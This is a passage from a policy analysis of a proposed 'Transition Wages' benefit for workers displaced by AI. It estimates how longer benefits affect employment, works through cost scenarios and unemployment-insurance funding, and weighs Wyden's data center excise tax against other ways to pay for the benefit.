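| Earlier American studies, before correction (0.33 to 0.49) | 0.20 to 0.30 weeks | 5.3 to 7.8 weeks |

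A reasonable central estimate is that 26 more weeks of benefits, without a training condition, would keep each worker out of work about four to six and a half weeks longer. For 100,000 displaced workers, that would add up to roughly 7,500 to 12,500 lost years of work. The loss would be 50,000 years if every worker put off taking a job for all 26 weeks.

These figures are rough, partly because most studies looked at changes smaller than doubling how long benefits can last. Displaced workers may also respond more strongly than the average claimant. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2024), in *UI Benefit Generosity and Labor Supply, 2002–20*, point out that a benefit is worth more relative to work when the next job pays less. The bookkeeper's $600 benefit, for example, is half her old wage but three quarters of the $800 she could earn now.

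More generous systems also tend to have larger effects. Cohen and Ganong predict an elasticity of 0.14 for Florida, which pays up to 12 weeks, and 0.80 for France, which pays up to two years and replaces about two thirds of wages. The Wyden draft would move American benefits closer to the French level. But the French figure is uncertain, because much of the apparent link between longer benefits and larger effects comes from a single Norwegian reform.

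### Do people who search longer find better-paid jobs?

Supporters hope that people with more time will find better jobs. But long unemployment can weaken people's skills or make employers less willing to hire them, and the two effects may cancel out.

The evidence on how longer benefits affect wages in new jobs is mixed. Johnston and Mas found that people who left benefits sooner because of Missouri's cut did not earn significantly less in their new jobs. Of three European studies they cite, one by David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber found no significant effect on wages, one by Schmieder and colleagues found that longer benefits lowered wages, and one by Arash Nekoei and Weber found that longer benefits raised them.

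If the bookkeeper spends five more weeks looking instead of taking the $800-a-week job, she gives up $4,000 in wages. She would need almost five years at a job that paid 2 percent more, or $816 a week, to make up that loss. More time to search is therefore a weak argument for Transition Wages, and the case for them depends much more on whether the training raises pay.

### When the extra weeks require a course

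The Missouri cut and the German age rules changed how long people could draw benefits while looking for work. Transition Wages would mostly pay people who had stopped looking, so the amount of work lost would depend on what each student would have done without the payment.

Suppose 100 displaced workers each take a 26-week course on Transition Wages. Thirty would have taken it anyway, living on savings or a partner's income, and another 30 would have searched for the whole 26 weeks without finding a job. Neither group gives up any work. The other 40 would have found jobs after six weeks, so they each give up 20 weeks of work. The average loss across all 100 is eight weeks, above the central range for benefits without a course. If 80 of the 100 would have found jobs after six weeks, the average loss would be 16 weeks.

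Hyman estimates that TAA participants gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, which is more than 12 weeks' pay at $800 a week, though their courses were often longer than 26 weeks.

Total employment might fall by less than the students' own employment does. If the bookkeeper enrolls in a course instead of taking the $800 job, another unemployed bookkeeper may get the job. This is more likely in a shrinking occupation, where many people compete for a few openings. Missouri's experience suggests the opposite, since employers there seem to have had jobs for everyone who searched harder. Cohen and Ganong found no average difference between the effects of giving longer benefits to some workers and giving them to a whole labor market, but their estimates are also consistent with a modest difference in either direction.

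The official unemployment rate leaves out students who are not looking for work, so it would not capture the loss. The rate could fall as more people enrolled. To measure the loss, evaluators would need to compare how many weeks participants and similar nonparticipants work over several years.

### Enrolling to keep the payment

A training requirement discourages people who only want more time, because attending classes takes effort. But it also gives claimants who are about to run out of benefits a reason to sign up for any course the state will approve. If the bookkeeper has found nothing by week 25, a 26-week course would bring her $15,600 in benefits at $600 a week, even if she expects to learn nothing useful.

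A worker who knows she can extend her benefits by taking a course might search less hard for a job from the start. Missouri's claimants changed their behavior months before their benefits were due to end. A state could check for this by looking at whether enrollments jump in the last weeks of regular benefits, and whether people choose courses that last exactly as long as the payments. The early application deadlines in Massachusetts and California make last-minute enrollment harder.

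The low take-up of existing state programs suggests that few people enroll just to keep their benefits. But strict approval rules or a lack of publicity may have kept enrollment low, and a well-known federal program might attract more people.

### Paying for extra weeks when jobs are plentiful

Unlike extended benefits, Transition Wages would reportedly be available when unemployment is low. They could therefore reduce employment more, because people who stop searching in a strong job market give up a better chance of finding a job. The German finding that longer benefits do more good for their cost in recessions supports this concern. But training seems to help most in a strong job market, so waiting for a recession could mean paying for courses when they help less.

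How much work someone gives up by enrolling depends mostly on the job market in their own occupation. A bookkeeper who has applied for every opening within reach and heard nothing gives up little, even when unemployment is low, while a programmer who could find another programming job within a month gives up much more. An eligibility test based on job openings in the worker's old occupation would therefore lead to less lost work than one that admitted anyone whose last job disappeared because of technology.

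## Who would pay for the extra weeks

If 100,000 displaced workers each drew $500 a week for 26 weeks, Transition Wages would cost $1.3 billion. There is no official estimate of what Wyden's bill would cost or what his companion tax on data centers would raise. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates the cost of a bill after a committee approves it, and no committee has voted on either draft.

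### How much the benefit could cost

The number of recipients depends on how many people lose their jobs to AI and how many of them retrain. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 155,000 a year. In both scenarios below, half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI enroll in a course. Job losses continue at the 2026 rate in the mild scenario and reach two million a year in the severe one. Two million is about a fifth of the new benefit claims Americans would file in a year at the low weekly rate of late 2026.

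| Scenario | Recipients per year | Cost at $500 a week | Cost at $900 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild displacement | 77,500 | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Round-number example | 100,000 | $1.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Severe displacement | 1,000,000 | $13.0 billion | $23.4 billion |

The $500 rate is close to today's average payment, and many workers would get $900 under Title I in a state where the average wage is $1,350. By comparison, regular benefits cost roughly $42 billion a year at May 2026 claim levels.

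These figures assume that everyone uses all 26 weeks. If the average student needed 15, the cost for 100,000 people at $500 a week would fall to $750 million. If Transition Wages lasted two years, as Roll Call's account of the draft suggests, the cost could reach $5.2 billion.

The eligibility test could affect the cost as much as AI does. At current claim levels, about 5.4 million people draw regular benefits in a year, and about 1.9 million of them use up all their weeks of benefits. If those 1.9 million could qualify regardless of why they lost their jobs, and one in ten of them enrolled in a 26-week course, the program would cost $2.5 billion a year even if AI displaced nobody.

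Tuition would be extra. Training under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) cost about $10,000 a year per worker, so half a year for 100,000 people would cost around $500 million. The scholarship pilot would probably pay for fewer people than that. States would also need staff to approve courses, check attendance and decide who counts as displaced.

### How employers fund unemployment insurance

Employers pay two payroll taxes for unemployment insurance. The state tax pays for regular benefits. The federal tax pays for states' administrative costs, the federal share of extended benefits, and loans to states that run out of money.

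The federal tax is nominally 6 percent of the first $7,000 each worker earns in a year. Employers in states that meet federal conditions get a credit of 5.4 percentage points, which leaves 0.6 percent, or $42 per worker. They therefore owe the same $42 for a cashier who earns $20,000 a year as for a programmer who earns $200,000. Congress has not raised the $7,000 limit since 1983.

States set their own limits on taxable pay, from $7,000 in California and Florida to more than $70,000 in Washington State. They also adjust each employer's tax rate to its history of layoffs, a practice called experience rating. A firm whose former workers have drawn a lot of benefits pays a higher rate than a similar firm that has kept its staff.

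Experience rating makes employers pay part of the cost of their layoffs, but the maximum tax rate limits how much. California's top rate is 6.2 percent of $7,000, or $434 a year for each worker. An employer already paying that rate owes no more tax when it lays off another bookkeeper who could draw $11,700 in regular benefits, so other employers make up the difference.

Each state keeps its unemployment tax revenue in its own account in the federal Unemployment Trust Fund. The state is supposed to build up a balance while unemployment is low and spend it in recessions. If the account runs out of money, the state borrows from the federal government to keep paying benefits. If the state takes more than about two years to repay, its employers start to lose part of their federal tax credit, and the loss grows each year.

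Some state funds are in much worse condition than others. Many states borrowed during the pandemic and have since repaid their loans, including New York, which cleared a debt of about $7 billion in 2025. California still owed about $20 billion at the end of that year. Because of that debt, its employers' federal unemployment tax for 2025 rose to $126 per worker, three times the normal amount. A state that is in debt when unemployment is low has no reserve for the next recession or for a new benefit.

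Title I of the Wyden draft could strain state funds more than Transition Wages would, because it would set higher minimums for regular benefits, which states pay for themselves. If it raised total spending on regular benefits by a quarter, the extra cost would be more than $10 billion a year, about eight times the cost of Transition Wages for 100,000 people. States would have to raise taxes on employers to cover it unless Congress gave them the money.

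### What the draft says about funding

In the U.S. Senate text of the draft, Section 201 is headed "Full Federal funding of extended unemployment compensation". The federal government now normally pays half the cost of extended benefits, and the states pay the rest. Under Section 201, the states would no longer pay their half. But Transition Wages come under Section 301, so Section 201 does not settle who would pay for them.

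Wyden's announcement does not say where the money for Section 301 would come from either. Federal funding seems likely, because it presents the data center tax as a way to pay for help to workers. If states had to pay, their employers would bear the cost through state payroll taxes, and California would be adding a benefit to a fund already in debt.

The heading of the Senate Finance Committee announcement calls the new levy an "Excise Tax for Data Centers to Fund Worker Assistance". Wyden intends the money for workers, but the announcement describes no dedicated fund that would reserve it for them. The tax and the benefits are also in separate drafts, so Congress could pass one without the other. In August, the committee's Democratic staff were still asking for comments on how to use the revenue, and wrote only that Wyden thought direct aid to people harmed by AI should be "a priority".

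By contrast, Senator Kelly's bill would put its tech taxes into a fund for workers. Without a provision of that kind, the revenue from data centers would go into the general budget, where Transition Wages would compete with other government spending. This wouldn't necessarily hurt recipients, because if the law entitled every qualified worker to the payments, the Treasury would owe them even if the tax didn't raise enough.

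### Wyden's tax on data centers

Wyden's plan for data centers would end some of their tax breaks and tax their revenue. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper released on August 6, gives the fullest account. Draft legislation followed on October 23. The white paper estimates that hyperscalers, the largest cloud and AI infrastructure companies, are spending roughly $700 billion on data centers this year, and argues that companies building at that pace need no subsidy.

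The most valuable of these tax breaks is probably bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. At the 21 percent corporate rate, a company that buys $1 billion of servers can cut its tax by $210 million in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total at $42 million a year. The Treasury would collect $168 million more in the first year and $42 million less in each of the next four. Ending the break would therefore raise the most money while construction was growing, and much less once it slowed.

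Both versions of the plan would also stop new data centers from benefiting from Opportunity Zones, which reduce capital gains tax for investors who put their gains into designated low-income areas. The August paper would have excluded rent from new data centers from the favorable tax treatment of real estate investment trusts. The October announcement doesn't mention those trusts, but adds research and development credits to the breaks that would end.

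The new excise tax would apply to a data center's gross receipts, meaning its revenue before any costs. The white paper gives the rate only as "low single-digit", and the October announcement gives no rate at all. The company that operates the data center would pay, even if another company owned the building. The August version has several exceptions:

- internet infrastructure
- small in-house data centers at companies that do not sell AI or cloud services
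- small local operators, unless they sell to a hyperscaler
- the share of a data center's assets that dates from before 2024, except for the largest companies

A company can easily avoid a sales tax if it uses its data center only for its own products, because it never sells the computing power. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would therefore estimate minimum receipts from the data center's costs plus a profit margin, and tax the higher of the estimate and the actual receipts. If the costs were $400 million and the margin was 10 percent, the company would owe tax on at least $440 million, which would be at least $13.2 million at a 3 percent rate. An operator would count as large enough if, for example, its data center assets had cost more than $25 billion.

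At 3 percent, the tax would need about $43 billion of taxable receipts to cover Transition Wages for 100,000 people, and $433 billion in the severe scenario. Without an official estimate, any revenue figure is a guess. If all of this year's $700 billion went into taxable data centers, and the formula counted a fifth of that cost each year, the tax on those assets would raise $4.2 billion a year. That is over three times the cost for 100,000 recipients, but less than a third of the cost in the severe scenario. The white paper also proposes using new revenue to address higher energy prices and strained local resources, which would leave less for workers.

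### Objections from industry and tax experts

Michel (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that a tax on revenue could take more than 100 percent of a data center's profit and might end new construction. Michel is right about the effect on profit when margins are very thin. A data center with $100 million in revenue and $98 million in costs makes a $2 million profit, and a 3 percent tax would take $3 million. If its costs were $70 million, the same tax would take a tenth of its profit. A company could also owe the tax in a year when it lost money. The objection is more serious for new operators that are still paying for their equipment than for the large, established companies the tax is meant to reach.

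Operators could raise their prices to cover the tax. The Tax Foundation, a research organization that generally favors simple, neutral taxes, objects to tax pyramiding, in which a tax on one business becomes part of the next one's costs. An accounting firm might pay more for its software, and its clients more for bookkeeping. The tax would then fall partly on other businesses and consumers, though it would also make replacing a bookkeeper with AI slightly less attractive.

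Legislators would also have to draw arbitrary lines. Another proposal the Tax Foundation describes would end the immediate deduction only for data centers that use at least 20 percent of their capacity for AI, and would make an exception for buildings with a high environmental rating. Wyden's white paper does not separate AI from other computing, so the tax could fall on data centers that stream films or store bank records. A company that ran a downloaded AI model on a few of its own servers, however, could replace its bookkeepers without owing the tax.

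A real estate industry group complains in Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) that the plan would treat data center assets worse than assets used for other purposes. Tax experts of differing politics share some of that concern. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that a common theme in their comments was neutrality, the principle that the tax code should not favor some kinds of investment over others. Under Wyden's plan, a factory could still deduct the full cost of a robot at once, even if the robot replaced workers, while a data center could not do the same for its servers.

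The present tax code is not neutral either. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, argues that sales tax exemptions, fast write-offs and lighter taxes on capital than on wages already subsidize the AI boom. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Someone who cares about neutrality could support the half of Wyden's plan that removes special breaks such as Opportunity Zones, which would make the code more neutral, and oppose the new tax on data centers alone, which would make it less neutral.

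Companies might also build data centers abroad. If an Ohio firm replaces its bookkeeper with an AI system that runs in Canada, Ohio loses the job and the United States collects no excise tax. The white paper leaves the treatment of foreign data centers for later, although it would tax services sold to Americans from data centers in space. President Trump has since announced a plan to tax American companies that build data centers abroad (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*), which would weaken this objection if it became law.

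Virginia's approach is milder than Wyden's. The state kept its tax breaks for investment in data centers but added a surtax on the electricity they use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026). Companies still have a reason to build there, but they help pay for the costs their data centers create once they are running. Wyden would end tax breaks for data centers and also tax their operations. The consumer group Public Citizen supports the new excise tax and ending the tax breaks, and suggests taxing data centers' energy use as well.

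### Should employers pay instead?

Congress could pay for Transition Wages by raising the federal unemployment tax. The collection system already exists, and the cost would be small if few people qualified. Spread over roughly 125 million private-sector jobs, $1.3 billion is about $10 per job, which would raise the usual tax from $42 to $52. The $13 billion in the severe scenario would instead add $104, raising the tax to $146.

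The argument for charging all employers is that unemployment insurance spreads a risk that no single firm controls. But a restaurant that never replaced anyone would help pay for benefits to workers displaced by AI at other firms. Employers may also pass payroll taxes on to workers through smaller raises. A higher payroll tax would make people more expensive to employ without changing the cost of software, an odd result for a program meant to help workers displaced by software.

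Employers that lay workers off could pay more than other employers. Ramzanali's list includes two charges on employers, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Suppose a company replaced a bookkeeper who earned $1,200 a week with software and had to pay the $13,000 cost of her Transition Wages. It would save that much in wages in about 11 weeks, not counting the price of the software. The charge would give the company some reason to retrain her for another job, but it would rarely change the decision to automate.

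Charging these employers would be fair only if the state could tell who was responsible, and AI sometimes hurts the firm that lays workers off. The small accounting firm that lost its clients to a rival using AI would owe the charge, while the rival would owe nothing. A new company that relied on AI from the start would have no layoffs to pay for. The charge would give employers another reason to deny AI's role in layoffs.

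### AI companies or taxpayers in general

Many supporters want the companies that profit from AI to pay. In the endorsements published by Senator Mark Kelly, Jason Goldman praises Kelly's bill because the industry would pay for it, so workers would not bear the whole cost. Ramzanali cites a poll for the advocacy group Working Families Power in which 69 percent of working-class voters favored taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers. The wording probably raised support, since it described the tax as falling on companies that had caused the harm.

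A tax on AI companies' profits would currently raise little from some of the best-known developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. Higher corporate taxes would reach the profitable companies that supply them with chips and computing power, but they would also fall on companies that have little to do with AI.

Other proposals would tax the use of AI directly. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and the energy that data centers use. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A token tax could raise money from an AI company that makes no profit.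 But tokens are a poor measure of lost jobs, since a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses may process more tokens than a company that uses it to replace its bookkeepers.

The remaining option is to use general tax revenue. If AI makes many goods and services cheaper, most people gain, which is a reason for them to help those who lose their jobs. The government also would not have to trace each layoff to a company or decide which computers count as AI. But about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to research Ramzanali cites. A cashier could pay for a software developer's retraining while the owners of AI companies paid relatively little. If AI shifted income from wages to profits, revenue from labor taxes would also shrink just as more people needed help.

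Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, from the Tax Policy Center, complains that lawmakers are debating which tax to choose before settling what they want it to do. The choice does depend on the aim. A charge on layoffs makes sense if the aim is to discourage employers from replacing people, and a tax on electricity makes sense if the aim is to make data centers pay for the strain they put on the power grid. If the aim is only to fund Transition Wages, a broad tax on corporate profits or capital income would raise the money with fewer arbitrary distinctions than a data center tax. The case for a data center tax is stronger if Congress also wants to compensate local communities.

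### When revenue and job losses do not rise together

More use of AI could increase both tax revenue from data centers and the number of displaced workers, but the two won't necessarily rise together. Better software could let the same data centers replace more workers without much increase in the centers' receipts. A collapse in AI investment would cut revenue while workers displaced in earlier years were still retraining. Revenue would also fall short if many communities refused to allow new data centers, as Weidinger warns.

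Timing could be a problem even if the tax eventually raised enough. Scott (2026) reports in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* that revenue from Virginia's new electricity tax has been slow to arrive, although the state's budget compromise depended on it. If Transition Wages and the federal tax began on the same day, the first students might need payments before the Treasury had collected much.

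State unemployment funds deal with the same difficulty by saving in good years and borrowing in bad ones. A dedicated fund for Transition Wages could do the same. If the tax raised $4.2 billion a year and mild displacement cost $1.0 billion a year, the fund would have $16 billion after five years. In the severe scenario, it would then need $8.8 billion a year more than the tax brought in, so its savings would last nearly two years. California's debt shows what can happen when a fund enters a crisis with too little saved. Congress would have to reserve the tax revenue for the fund by law and leave it there in years when few people needed benefits.
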